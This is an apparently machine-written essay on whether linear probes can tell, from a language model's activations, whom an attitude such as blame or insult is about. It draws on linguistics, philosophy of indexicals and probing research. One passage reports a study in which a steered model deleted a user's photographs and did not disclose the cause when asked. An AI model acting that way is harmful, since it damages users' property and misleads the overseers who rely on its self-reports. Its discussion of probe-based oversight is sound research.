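# Can linear probes tell whom an attitude is about from the grammar that expresses it?

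## What would a probe have to detect to find the object of an attitude?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, to find out what information they contain. The method became popular in language research in the second half of the 2010s. Its targets were modest then, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers now train probes for emotions, blame and pain, and some of them claim that a model represents such a state differently when it concerns the self rather than somebody else. That claim depends on what the attitude is about.

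Four short sentences, and a fifth for contrast, show what a probe would have to detect. In each, someone (the holder) has an attitude about someone (the object), and particular words (the form) express that object.

| Sentence | Holder | Object | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna blamed herself" | Anna | Anna | reflexive pronoun |
| "Anna blamed her" | Anna | another woman | plain pronoun, third person |
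| "Anna blamed Ben" | Anna | Ben | name |
| "You are useless" (a user to a model) | the user | the model | pronoun, second person |
| "I am useless" (a user to a model) | the user | the user | pronoun, first person |

Ben and the other woman are external referents, which are objects other than the holder. Ben is identified by name. English grammar rules out Anna as the referent of "her", but only the earlier text can establish which other woman is meant. In "You are useless", no word refers to the holder, and "you" refers to the model only because the user is typing to it, whereas in a novel the same words would be about a character.

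So the object of an attitude can stay the same while the grammatical form changes, and vice versa. "Anna blamed herself" and "Anna held nobody but Anna responsible" have the same object in different forms, while the insult in the chat and the insult in the novel have the same form but different objects. A probe that detects the object would score the first two alike and the second two differently, while a probe that detects the form would do the opposite.

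### Two senses of "self"

Studies often merge two properties under the word "self". An attitude is self-directed when its holder and its object are the same individual, whoever that is. It is model-directed when its object is the language model reading the text, regardless of who holds it.

A user's "You are useless" is model-directed but not self-directed, because the contempt is the user's. A user's "I am useless" is only self-directed, and "Anna blamed Ben" is neither. If a model writes "I am useless" in its own reply, the sentence is both, provided we count the model, or the character it plays, as the holder of an attitude.

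*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), a study of a "pain direction" in 25 open-weight models, uses "self-directed" for harm that a user aims at the model. The term is understandable because the study looks for a representation of pain as something that happens "to me", and an insult from the user does concern the self from the model's side. But it hides the difference between harm aimed at the model and harm that speakers aim at themselves, which matters for the study's controls. One control rewrites users' insults as self-insults, so "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". This single edit stops the insult from being directed at the model, directs it at the speaker, and swaps the pronoun.

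Pain complicates this further because it always has a holder but need not have an object in the way that blame does. The question for "My tooth hurts" is whose pain it is, while for "You're an idiot" it is whom the speaker is attacking. Tagliabue and colleagues test both under the heading of self-relevance, but a result on one does not automatically apply to the other.

*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) uses "self" more loosely. It describes a direction for "self-referential processing" and tests it by comparing prompts that ask the model to examine what happens inside it with prompts on topics such as the freezing of water. "Self" here means that the model is the topic, and the prompts need not involve anyone's attitude towards anyone.

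### What a linear probe computes

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to every vector. The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. If h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, then, with normalisation left out,

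h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is the activation on which a probe works.

Because of attention, the activation at one token can contain information about others. In the lowest layers, the vector for "herself" reflects little more than the word. Some layers later, it may also contain the information that Anna did the blaming. What a probe can find therefore depends on which layer and token the researcher chooses. In chat models, researchers often choose the reply position, the last token before the model starts to answer, where the whole message is already available. The activation there may also contain information about the coming reply and its speaker.

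Given an activation h, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight, sums the products and a constant b, and assigns the text to one class if the result is above zero and to the other if it is below. The weights come from labelled examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect texts with known labels, run them through the model, record the activations from a layer, fit the classifier, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples.

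There is a cheaper way to get a set of weights, which needs no fitting. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation of one class of texts minus the average of the other:

v = mean(h in class A) − mean(h in class B).

The subtraction removes whatever the two classes share on average and keeps everything else. If class A consists of self-blame with reflexives and class B of other-blame with names, v contains the effect of the reflexive along with any effect of the object, and the subtraction does not separate them.

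Four measures turn such directions into results:

- The projection of an activation on a direction, v·h divided by the length of v, says how far the activation lies along it.
- Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
- A z-score restates a projection as its distance from the average of a pool of texts, in standard deviations. A z of +0.4 is therefore relative to the pool, and with other texts in the pool the same activation would get another value.
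- AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

None of these indicates why the texts differ. An AUC of 0.98 means that the ranking is correct for 98 of every 100 random pairs. Sorting texts by their pronouns could produce that figure just as well as sorting them by whom they are about.

### Decodable, represented, used

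Suppose a probe separates "Anna blamed herself" from "Anna blamed Ben" almost perfectly on new sentences. One might conclude that information about the object can be decoded from the activations, that the model represents the object itself rather than something that accompanies it, or that the model uses this representation to produce its output. People easily move from the first claim to the third, but each step needs its own evidence.

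Decodability has a precise meaning in terms of information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, its average surprise, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is given. A yes/no label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of one bit. A probe that gets such a label right 97% of the time leaves at most about 0.2 bits of uncertainty, so the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. A high score on held-out text is therefore good evidence for the first claim.

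But a probe can predict the label without detecting the object of the attitude. If every self-blame sentence in a dataset contains a reflexive and no other sentence does, the labels for "holder and object coincide" and "contains a reflexive" are identical. The activations then carry the same amount of information about both, and no score on that dataset can show which one the probe detects. Researchers usually try to reduce this problem with minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in a single element chosen by the experimenter.

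*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows the effect in a controlled experiment. The representation contained only the feature for another task, not the feature behind the concept being probed. When the two features were uncorrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which correctly indicated that the concept was absent. The accuracy rose as the correlation increased, falsely indicating that the representation contained the concept.

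Part of a probe's score may also come from what it learns in training rather than from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorising words. On ELMo, an early neural language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though 71.2% is still a lot of memorising. Attitudes towards self and other look especially easy to memorise, because English has only a handful of reflexive pronouns.

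The second claim, that the model represents the object as such, needs an account of what representing is. On a purely informational account, there would be little left to show once a probe succeeds. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the connection explicit: if representing is a matter of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire, then probes are direct evidence of it. Yetman asks for more. He offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary:

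- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that stays robust when circumstances change a little.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. A walker uses the map to follow the streets and does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. In Anna's case, the activation at "herself" carries information about a word that ends in "-self" and about the person Anna blames. To show that it represents the person, one would look for behaviour that concerns her, such as answering whom Anna blamed or continuing the story with the right character feeling guilty. That behaviour would have to depend on the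 state, even when a name or a description replaces the reflexive. A state that mattered only for making the pronoun agree with "Anna" would represent something about the grammar.

Yetman's last condition includes a kind of use, so the second and third claims overlap on his account. They are still worth separating, because a direction can have effects without being about the object. For example, the model surely uses the form of a pronoun, if only to write grammatical English.

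A probe can also decode information that a model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about as well as they did from models trained on ordinary data (82.2% against 82.4% for the simplest model, with chance at 50%). Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, accuracy for tense in that model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. These were small models from before the current generation, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the numbers do not carry over to a linear probe on a modern chat model. The reasoning still applies, because information can enter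 the activations with the words and remain there unused.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. The most common is steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing whether the output changes as expected. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a successful probe as a source of hypotheses that interventions or other methods then have to confirm. But Barez and colleagues point out that one intervention may affect several features at once. If v mixes form and object, adding v changes both, and a change in behaviour shows that something in the mixture has an effect without showing which part.

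A claim that a model uses information should also specify what the model uses it for. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pain direction to open-weight models and found that a linear probe could then tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the models were about to report on their state. Under the pain direction, one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. When asked afterwards what had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials. The pain direction therefore had a large effect on the model's choices but no effect that Ferrara could find on its reports.

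A probe score alone therefore supports only a weak form of the first of the three claims, that the activations encode the object or something correlated with it in the data.

### Why it matters whose state it is

This question matters to people who monitor models. Ferrara notes that oversight and welfare assessments rely increasingly on what models report about themselves, and his results are a reason to distrust those reports. That makes readings from the activations more valuable, but only if the probes detect what they are labelled as detecting. If a probe meant to detect hostility towards the model has instead learned to detect the grammatical second person, it will raise an alarm at "You are wonderful" and miss "This assistant is useless".

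The other group works on model welfare, the question of whether anything can go well or badly for a model in a morally relevant way. Tagliabue and colleagues argue that a state can matter for a subject's welfare only if it is that subject's own. A representation that responded equally to "I am in pain" and "someone is in pain" would be information about pain in general. This seems right, and it means that a welfare claim requires more than finding the object of an attitude. When a user writes "You are useless", the user holds the contempt and the model is its object. A probe that correctly detected this would show that the model had worked out whom the user was insulting, as any competent reader would. It would not show whether the model itself held a state that functions like being hurt.

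It is unclear who that holder would be. Tagliabue and colleagues list the candidates: the network itself, the Assistant persona (the character a chat model answers as), any other character the conversation assigns to the network, and whoever speaks next. They write that their results do not decide between these candidates. In an ordinary chat all of them coincide, so a probe trained and tested only on ordinary chats will get the same score whichever one it tracks.

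## Which cues in a sentence go together with the object?

English grammar itself ties form to object. "Anna blamed herself" can only be about Anna, and "Anna blamed her" can only be about someone else. Linguists usually explain this with two principles from binding theory, the account of how pronouns find their referents that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work of 1981:

- Principle A: a reflexive pronoun ("herself") must refer to the same individual as another expression nearby, normally the subject of its own clause.
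- Principle B: a plain pronoun ("her") in the same place must not.

In "Susan thinks that Jill should praise herself", the reflexive refers to Jill, because Susan is the subject of a different clause. If "her" replaces "herself", it refers to Susan or a third woman, but not to Jill.

Like a plain pronoun, a name in object position is a sign of an external referent. "Anna blamed Anna" suggests two women called Anna, unless the speaker wants a contrast ("Everyone else blamed Ben, but Anna blamed Anna").

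Linguists still disagree about what counts as nearby. Haspelmath (2019), in *Comparing reflexive constructions in the world's languages*, doubts that the usual structural definition works even for English. He prefers to rank positions, with the subject highest, then the object, then phrases with a preposition, then positions inside a noun phrase or a subordinate clause. A reflexive must refer back to something higher in the ranking, so "My friend praised herself" is grammatical and "Herself praised my friend" is not.

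On either account, a third-person pronoun directly after the verb shows whether the subject and object are the same individual. In sentences like "Anna blamed her", where the subject is the one who holds the attitude, it also shows whether the attitude is self-directed. This is a rule of the language, so collecting more ordinary text will not weaken the correlation.

Self-directed cases are also rare. Haspelmath's earlier paper, *A Frequentist Explanation of Some Universals of Reflexive Marking*, cites a count of 103 pronoun objects in spoken American English, of which 101 referred to someone or something other than the subject. The label "subject and object coincide" therefore has an entropy of only about 0.14 bits in such speech, and the form of the pronoun removes all of that uncertainty. A probe that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore have to collect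 or write extra self-directed sentences, and unless they take care, most of these will contain a reflexive.

This problem particularly affects attitudes because of the verbs that express them. "He undressed" can mean that he undressed himself, but "he hated" cannot mean that he hated himself. Haspelmath attributes this difference to speakers leaving out what listeners can predict. People often wash, shave and dress themselves, so many languages mark these uses briefly or not at all. They more often hate, criticise or attack others, so the unexpected self-directed use needs a clear marker. Janic and Puddu (2023) count English among the many languages that require a reflexive with verbs like "hate".

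### Where form and object come apart

The rule covers only some of the ways English expresses attitudes. Some sentences with a reflexive express no self-directed attitude, and English can also express such an attitude without a reflexive.

| Sentence | Form | Whose attitude, and about whom |
|---|---|---|
| "The minister himself blamed Ben" | reflexive used for emphasis | the minister's, about Ben |
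| "Behave yourself" | reflexive that the verb requires | no self-directed attitude; the reproach is the speaker's, about the listener |
| "Anna warned Ben about himself" | reflexive that refers back to Ben | Anna's, about Ben |
| "I hate what I have become" | clause | the speaker's, about the speaker |
| "He despised the man in the mirror" | description | his, about himself, if the reflection is his |
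| "Ben was full of self-loathing" | part of a noun | Ben's, about Ben |
| "Anna thought that she was useless" | plain pronoun in a subordinate clause | Anna's, about Anna or another woman |
| "Anna hated her voice" | possessive pronoun | Anna's, about her own voice or another woman's |
| "Anna felt guilty" | no words for the object | Anna's, about Anna |
| "I blame us" | plain pronoun, plural | the speaker's, about a group that includes the speaker |

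The emphatic "himself" in the first row looks the same as the reflexive object in "The minister blamed himself". A probe that detects the word would give both sentences a high score, although only one reports self-blame. In "Anna warned Ben about himself", the reflexive refers to Ben, who is not the holder. Automatically labelling sentences by searching for "-self" would mislabel the first three rows.

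The possessive in "Anna hated her voice" is a far more common source of ambiguity. English has no reflexive possessive, so "her" can refer to Anna or to another woman. Haspelmath counted "his" in the first twenty chapters of an English Bible and found that it referred to the subject in 43 of 81 cases (53%). In 19 others it referred to someone named alongside, as in "Noah and his sons", and in the remaining 19 to somebody else. The form of a possessive pronoun therefore hardly helps, and a reader has to work out the referent from the story. The same is true of some phrases with a preposition, since "Jane saw a snake near her" and "Jane saw a snake near herself" can both be about a snake close to Jane.

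"I blame us" is hard to label because the object is a group that includes the holder. English has no single reflexive for this case, so "Maria criticised themselves" cannot mean that she criticised herself and the others. Whoever builds a dataset has to decide whether to count such sentences as self-directed, count them as other-directed or leave them out.

In other languages, grammatical form is even less closely tied to the object. Spanish "se" marks self-blame in "Ana se culpa" ("Ana blames herself"), but "Se culpa a Ben" means that people blame Ben, and "se odian" can mean that two people hate each other. In "Ana se lo reprochó", Ana may have reproached herself or somebody else, because "le" ("to him" or "to her") also becomes "se" before "lo". German has a separate reflexive pronoun in the third person but not in the first, so "Ich hasse mich" ("I hate myself") and "Ben hasst mich" ("Ben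 hates me") both use "mich" and differ only in the subject and the verb ending.

In some languages, only the context shows whether a pronoun refers to the subject or to someone else. Haspelmath cites a sentence from Jambi Malay, a language of Indonesia, "dio cinto dio", which can mean "he loves him" or "he loves himself". Plain pronouns in Old English could also be read either way. Mandarin has a reflexive, "ziji", but it can refer to a subject outside its own clause. In the Mandarin for "Zhangsan thinks that Lisi knows that Wangwu likes ziji", "ziji" may refer to any of the three people. A probe that had learned only to detect a reflexive would not identify the object correctly in any of these sentences, but a competent reader often could from the context.

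### What another person adds to the sentence

If a researcher removed every pronoun from the activations, so that a probe could not tell "herself" from "her", several other differences between self-blame and blame of others would remain, because blaming someone else brings another person into the text.

The most obvious cue is the number of people. "Anna blamed Ben" involves two people, while "Anna blamed herself" involves only one. A probe that detected a second person would separate these sentences without any information about who blamed whom.

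External referents also usually have a name or a description. In a sample that Haspelmath took from the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts, 86 uses of "kill" had an object other than the subject. In 59 of them the object was a full noun phrase, and in 27 a pronoun. A small calculation shows how much this could contribute to a probe's score. If a cue occurs in a share p of one class and a share q of the other, a probe that detects only this cue reaches

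AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2.

The probe ranks a pair correctly when only the member of the first class has the cue, ranks it wrongly when only the other member has it, and otherwise ranks it at chance. For "kill", p, the share of external objects that are full noun phrases, is 59/86, or 0.69. The corresponding share for reflexive objects, q, is zero because they are never full noun phrases. The AUC is then 0.84. For "wash", where 28 of 35 external objects were full noun phrases, it is 0.90. The samples are small, but a cue unrelated to attitudes can clearly produce a score in this range.

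Gender is a subtler cue. A reflexive always agrees with the expression it refers back to, so in "Anna blamed herself" the subject and the object are both female. If the external referents in a dataset include both men and women, a difference in gender means that the holder and the object are different people, and agreement makes it more likely that they are the same. Using only women would remove this cue, but it would also make every "her" in the dataset more ambiguous.

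Animacy (whether the object is a living being) can work in the same way. People blame the weather, the government or a faulty brake, but the object of "blames herself" is a person. Haspelmath restricted one of his counts to living objects for this kind of reason, and a probing dataset needs the same restriction.

The remaining cues on this side are length and position. "Herself" is longer than "her", and Haspelmath proposes that no language has a main reflexive form shorter than its plain pronoun. The relevant length for a probe is the number of tokens, which depends on the model's tokenizer. A common word such as "herself" may be a single token, while an unusual surname may take three or four. Each extra token shifts the words after it, so a probe at a fixed position could be comparing different words in the two classes.

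Objects also differ in how recently the text mentioned them. The person "herself" refers to has usually appeared a few words earlier in the same clause. The person "her" refers to often comes from a previous sentence, and "Ben" may be new to the story. A probe could therefore detect whether the object was mentioned recently, a cue found in many self-directed sentences and some other-directed ones.

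### Cues outside the object

The verb alone can be informative about the object. Haspelmath collected a little over 200 pronoun objects for each of four German verbs:

| German verb | Plain pronoun | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|
| "waschen" (wash) | 66 | 141 |
| "verteidigen" (defend) | 43 | 162 |
| "hören" (hear) | 196 | 8 |
| "hassen" (hate) | 160 | 14 |

"Hassen" also occurred 37 times with a pronoun that means "each other". If we exclude those cases and pool the rest, "wash" and "defend" account for 93% of the reflexives and 23% of the plain pronouns. By the same formula, a probe that detected only which pair the verb came from would reach an AUC of 0.85. This figure depends on having about the same number of examples of each verb, which would not happen in ordinary German text. But a researcher who generates sentences from a list of verbs does something similar, and the list then determines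 how strong the cue is.

Adjectives for emotions show the same pattern in English. In the British National Corpus, Haspelmath found that 39 of 251 pronouns after "proud of" were reflexive (16%), compared with none of 41 after "jealous of", because jealousy normally requires another person. If a dataset uses "proud" for attitudes to oneself and "jealous" for attitudes to others, a probe can learn the adjectives instead of the object.

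Grammatical person (first, second or third) is a cue whose meaning changes with the speaker. John Perry explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* (1997) that "I" and "you" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Diaries, apologies and confessions contain much first-person self-blame, whereas a complaint about a colleague is mostly in the third person. In a chat, "you" usually refers to the model, so the second person is correlated with model-directed text.

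Emotion is the hardest of these cues to deal with. Someone who blames herself is likely to feel guilty or ashamed, and someone who blames another person is likely to be angry. The two kinds of text will then differ well beyond the sentence with the pronoun, with words such as "sorry" and "regret" in the first and "unfair" and "revenge" in the second. A chat model would probably also answer them differently, reassuring a guilty user and perhaps asking an angry one what happened. A probe at the reply position might detect the coming reassurance.

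Guilt is arguably part of self-blame rather than a confound. We can replace a pronoun without changing what Anna thinks, but if we replace her guilt with anger, it is less clear that she still has the same attitude towards a different object. A probe that detects guilt may therefore be enough for a researcher who wants to find self-blame as a whole. But such a probe doesn't show that the model represents whom the blame concerns, because it could tell guilt from anger without identifying anyone.

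Researchers can hold many of these cues constant by comparing pairs of sentences, but not every sentence has a suitable partner. For example, "behave" cannot take "Ben" as its object. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, a 2023 position paper, notes that close minimal pairs do not exist for every construction.

### Thinking of oneself as oneself

"The object is the holder" covers two different situations, as a well-known example from philosophy shows. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each round. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart.

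From the beginning, Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He was that shopper, so his belief was about himself, but he did not know it. He would have expressed his later belief with "I", and he argues that no name or description can replace that word. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the shop" has the same problem, and it may also be false of him.

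In a second version, Perry sees his own reflection in a mirror, takes it for another customer, and says, "He is making a mess." He is referring to himself without realizing it, so he would push his cart faster to catch up with the man. Torres et al. describe a similar case and add that Perry believes he himself is not making a mess, so he holds opposite opinions about the same person.

The same can happen with blame. Suppose Anna reads an anonymous report of a road accident and blames the driver. She was the driver, but an injury has erased her memory of that day. She is both the holder and the object of the blame, so her attitude is self-directed by the definition used so far. Yet she is angry with the driver and feels no guilt. If she recovers her memory, the object stays the same, but her feelings and the words she would use probably change. Guilt therefore seems to depend on whether Anna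 recognises herself as the driver, as well as on whom she blames.

Philosophers call an attitude towards oneself as oneself an attitude *de se*. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis defines a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a property as the set of possible individuals that have it. On his account, to believe something *de se* is to ascribe a property to oneself.

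He supports this with a story of two gods who know exactly which world they live in and therefore know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If the god on the tallest mountain found out, he would ascribe to himself the property of living there, which the other god lacks, but he would learn no new proposition.

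On Lewis's account, *de se* blame differs from the relation in "Anna blames Ben" with Anna put in Ben's place. *Primitive Self-Ascription*, a 2015 essay on Lewis, stresses that self-ascription is a basic notion of its own, not the act of ascribing a property to another person with oneself substituted as the target. A probe that detects *de se* blame should therefore not give a high score to Anna before she recovers her memory, although a probe that detects whether two names pick out the same individual should.

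Perry's own solution complicates the role of grammar. He distinguishes what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, and each will look in his or her own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different shopper. Perry adds that, for articulate and sincere adults, readiness to use the sentence with "I" is one criterion for being in that state. The link between the first person and *de se* attitudes is therefore not accidental, and an experimenter who removes the first person may also remove some of the best evidence that the holder recognises herself.

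The grammar of a sentence is not perfect evidence of whether someone is thinking of himself as himself. Lewis discusses an example from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire". The pronoun "he" is not reflexive, but the sentence usually means that the editor knows this of himself as himself. A person may also use a description such as "the man in the mirror" whether or not he recognises his reflection.

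*The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) disputes the importance that Perry gives to indexicals, arguing that a person who acts does not, in general, have to take account of the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. Perry (2022) returned to the question in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* to explain what he had meant. The dispute over the word "I" matters little for labelling texts. Labelling requires only that the shopper can have a belief about himself without recognising that it is about him, and that he behaves differently once he does.

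The same gap can occur in model-directed text. A user may paste in a harsh review that calls a chatbot useless and identifies it only by its product name. If that chatbot runs on the model reading the review, the criticism is model-directed, whether or not the model's activations connect the product name with the "you" of the conversation.

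## Can a linear probe read "holder and object are the same" at all?

Suppose a researcher has removed all of these cues, so that an activation contains only who holds the attitude and whom it is about. If the model merely stores the holder and the object side by side, no linear probe can reliably tell whether they are the same person.

### The exclusive-or problem

Anna and Ben can each blame themselves or each other, which gives four sentences. Suppose the activation for each sentence is the sum of a vector p for the holder and a vector q for the object:

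h(holder, object) = p(holder) + q(object).

The vectors p(Anna) and q(Anna) may be completely different. The activations of the two self-directed sentences add up to p(Anna) + q(Anna) + p(Ben) + q(Ben). The activations of the other two sentences add up to the same four vectors, so

h(Anna, Anna) + h(Ben, Ben) = h(Anna, Ben) + h(Ben, Anna).

A linear probe applies the same weights and constant to every activation, so its scores satisfy this equation too. To classify all four sentences correctly, it would have to score both self-directed sentences above zero and the other two below zero. The two totals would then differ, which the equation rules out. The probe can therefore classify at most three of the four correctly, for example by labeling a sentence "self-directed" only when Anna is both holder and object.

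Ranking the sentences works no better. Two pairs of numbers with the same total have the same midpoint, so one pair always lies between the numbers of the other. This makes the AUC exactly 0.5 for every direction.

Telling whether the holder and object are the same is an exclusive-or (XOR) problem. An exclusive or is true when exactly one of two statements is true, here "the holder is Anna" and "the object is Anna". If there are only two people, somebody is blaming somebody else when exactly one statement is true, and the blame is self-directed when both or neither are true. With more than two people, the same argument applies to each pair. If everybody appears equally often in each role within both classes, the two class averages are identical, so the difference-in-means direction is zero and can't separate the classes at all.

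The exclusive-or problem arises only when both the holder and the object vary. In a collection of diary entries that contrasts "I blame myself" with "I blame Ben", the writer is always the holder, so the probe only has to detect whether the object is the writer. It could score perfectly on those entries and still classify "Ben blames me" as self-directed. The problem also does not arise for model-directed text, because whether an insult is aimed at the model depends only on the object.

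When both roles vary and a linear probe still succeeds, the activation must contain something besides the two people. In the simplest case, the self-directed sentences share an extra vector m:

h(Anna, Anna) + h(Ben, Ben) − h(Anna, Ben) − h(Ben, Anna) = 2m.

The model may have produced m by comparing the holder with the object, or m may instead reflect a word such as "herself" or "himself", which requires no comparison. The algebra and the probe's score are the same in both cases. Datasets without reflexives exclude that cue, but a repeated name can take its place, since a model can detect that "Anna" occurs twice without determining whether the text is about one woman or two.

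Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, show how a model can use a cue in place of a comparison. They trained small language models on sequences of arbitrary tokens in which the third token repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Each model saw one example and had to complete a new sequence by the same rule. Some attention heads learned to look from the third token back to the matching earlier one. To test whether the models used the result, they averaged the activations at the third token under each rule and swapped one average for the other. In 98% of trials, the model then gave the answer that the opposite rule required.

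Li and Webb then changed the training data so that each token occurred in only one of the two roles. A model could now infer the rule from the third token without comparing it with anything. Accuracy on new sequences of the same kind stayed near its maximum, but exchanging activations now changed almost no answers. When the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. Models with larger vocabularies passed, so a cue in the training data does not always prevent a model from learning the rule. But accuracy on sequences like those in training could not show which models had learned it.

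### Comparisons that nobody needs

A further complication is that language models may represent exclusive-ors for which they have no evident use. A forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tested this on Llama-2-13B, using true and false statements about cities, some of them negated, with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of two things was true: that the text began with "Alice" and that it contained "not".

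Chance alone does not seem to explain the result. When the author shuffled the model's weights, the probe could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but on the combination it no longer beat the 75% that a simpler rule achieves. But the finding may not generalize. One commenter tried a similar experiment on another model and reached at most 75%, though they stressed that they had low confidence in this result.

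Another commenter on the post suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for instance because the same attention heads have to carry both. A probe can find this difference if it is systematic. In the case of blame, the model might represent "Anna as object" a little differently when Anna is also the holder. This would produce an extra vector m even though the model had no need to compute whether holder and object are the same. A probe could therefore score high for an uninteresting reason even on a dataset with no surface cues. An accidental difference of this kind may not point in the same direction for Carla and David as for Anna and Ben, which is a good reason to test probes on people who did not occur in training.

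### Roles and fillers

The sum of a holder vector and an object vector is a simple case of an older idea about how a network could store structure. In a tensor product representation, each word or person is a filler and each position in the structure is a role. The network binds a filler f to a role r by multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of products, and then adds up the grids for all the roles:

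E = f(Anna) ⊗ r(holder) + f(Ben) ⊗ r(object).

The symbol ⊗ stands for this multiplication, which lets the network distinguish "Anna blames Ben" from "Ben blames Anna", although both contain the same two people. Multiplying E by an unbinding vector u recovers the object. The product of u with r(object) is 1 and its product with every other role vector is 0, so only f(Ben) remains. Unbinding is linear, so a linear probe can do it.

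The multiplication might seem to remove the exclusive-or problem, but it doesn't. In the simplest version, each combination of person and role has a number of its own:

| Sentence | Anna as holder | Ben as holder | Anna as object | Ben as object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna blames Anna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben blames Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anna blames Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben blames Anna | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

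The first two rows add up to 1, 1, 1, 1, and so do the last two. The network multiplies a person by a role but never multiplies one person by another. Telling whether the holder is the object therefore still requires extracting both fillers and comparing them, for example by multiplying them, which a linear probe cannot do.

Real models seem to have at least some of this structure. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated every sentence of the form "the chef will help the linguist" from 77 occupations and five verbs, 29,645 sentences in all. They trained separate linear probes to identify the subject, the verb and the object, and tested them on sentences that the probes had not seen. For three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, the accuracies were:

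| Embedding model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3% | 100% | 96.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

Guessing would identify a subject or an object about 1.3% of the time. The researchers also probed three ordinary language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) at the full stop after the sentence, and report high accuracies there.

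They then fitted a tensor product representation to each model's activations and calculated the probes' weights from it instead of training them. The derived probes for ModernBERT were noticeably worse than the trained ones (90% for subjects and 92% for objects), but those for the other two embedding models reached at least 98%. This is fairly strong evidence that a linear probe can read each role separately. It also suggests that a model stores "chef" in related ways as subject and as object, since the derived probes for both roles used the same filler vectors.

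Whether the models represent equality between the roles remains open. The set contains 385 sentences in which the subject and object are the same noun, such as "the chef will help the chef", but Zhang and McCoy report no probe for this property. A probe that always output "different" would be right 98.7% of the time, so the set would have to be balanced before such a test. Even then, a probe that identified the chef sentence would have detected a repeated noun, not one person in both roles, because the sentence normally describes two chefs. If there were only one, English would use "himself" or "herself" as the object.

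The fit of the tensor products doesn't settle the question either. They accounted for 64% to 74% of the variance in the three language models' activations, so the rest could include the result of a comparison. A feature that distinguishes only 1.3% of the sentences also has about a twentieth of the variance it would have in a balanced set, so even an excellent fit could miss it.

### How models link people to attributes

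To represent an attitude correctly, a model has to connect each person with what the text says about them, which researchers call binding. Probes for the beliefs of different characters also depend on binding, because the model must connect each belief with the right character.

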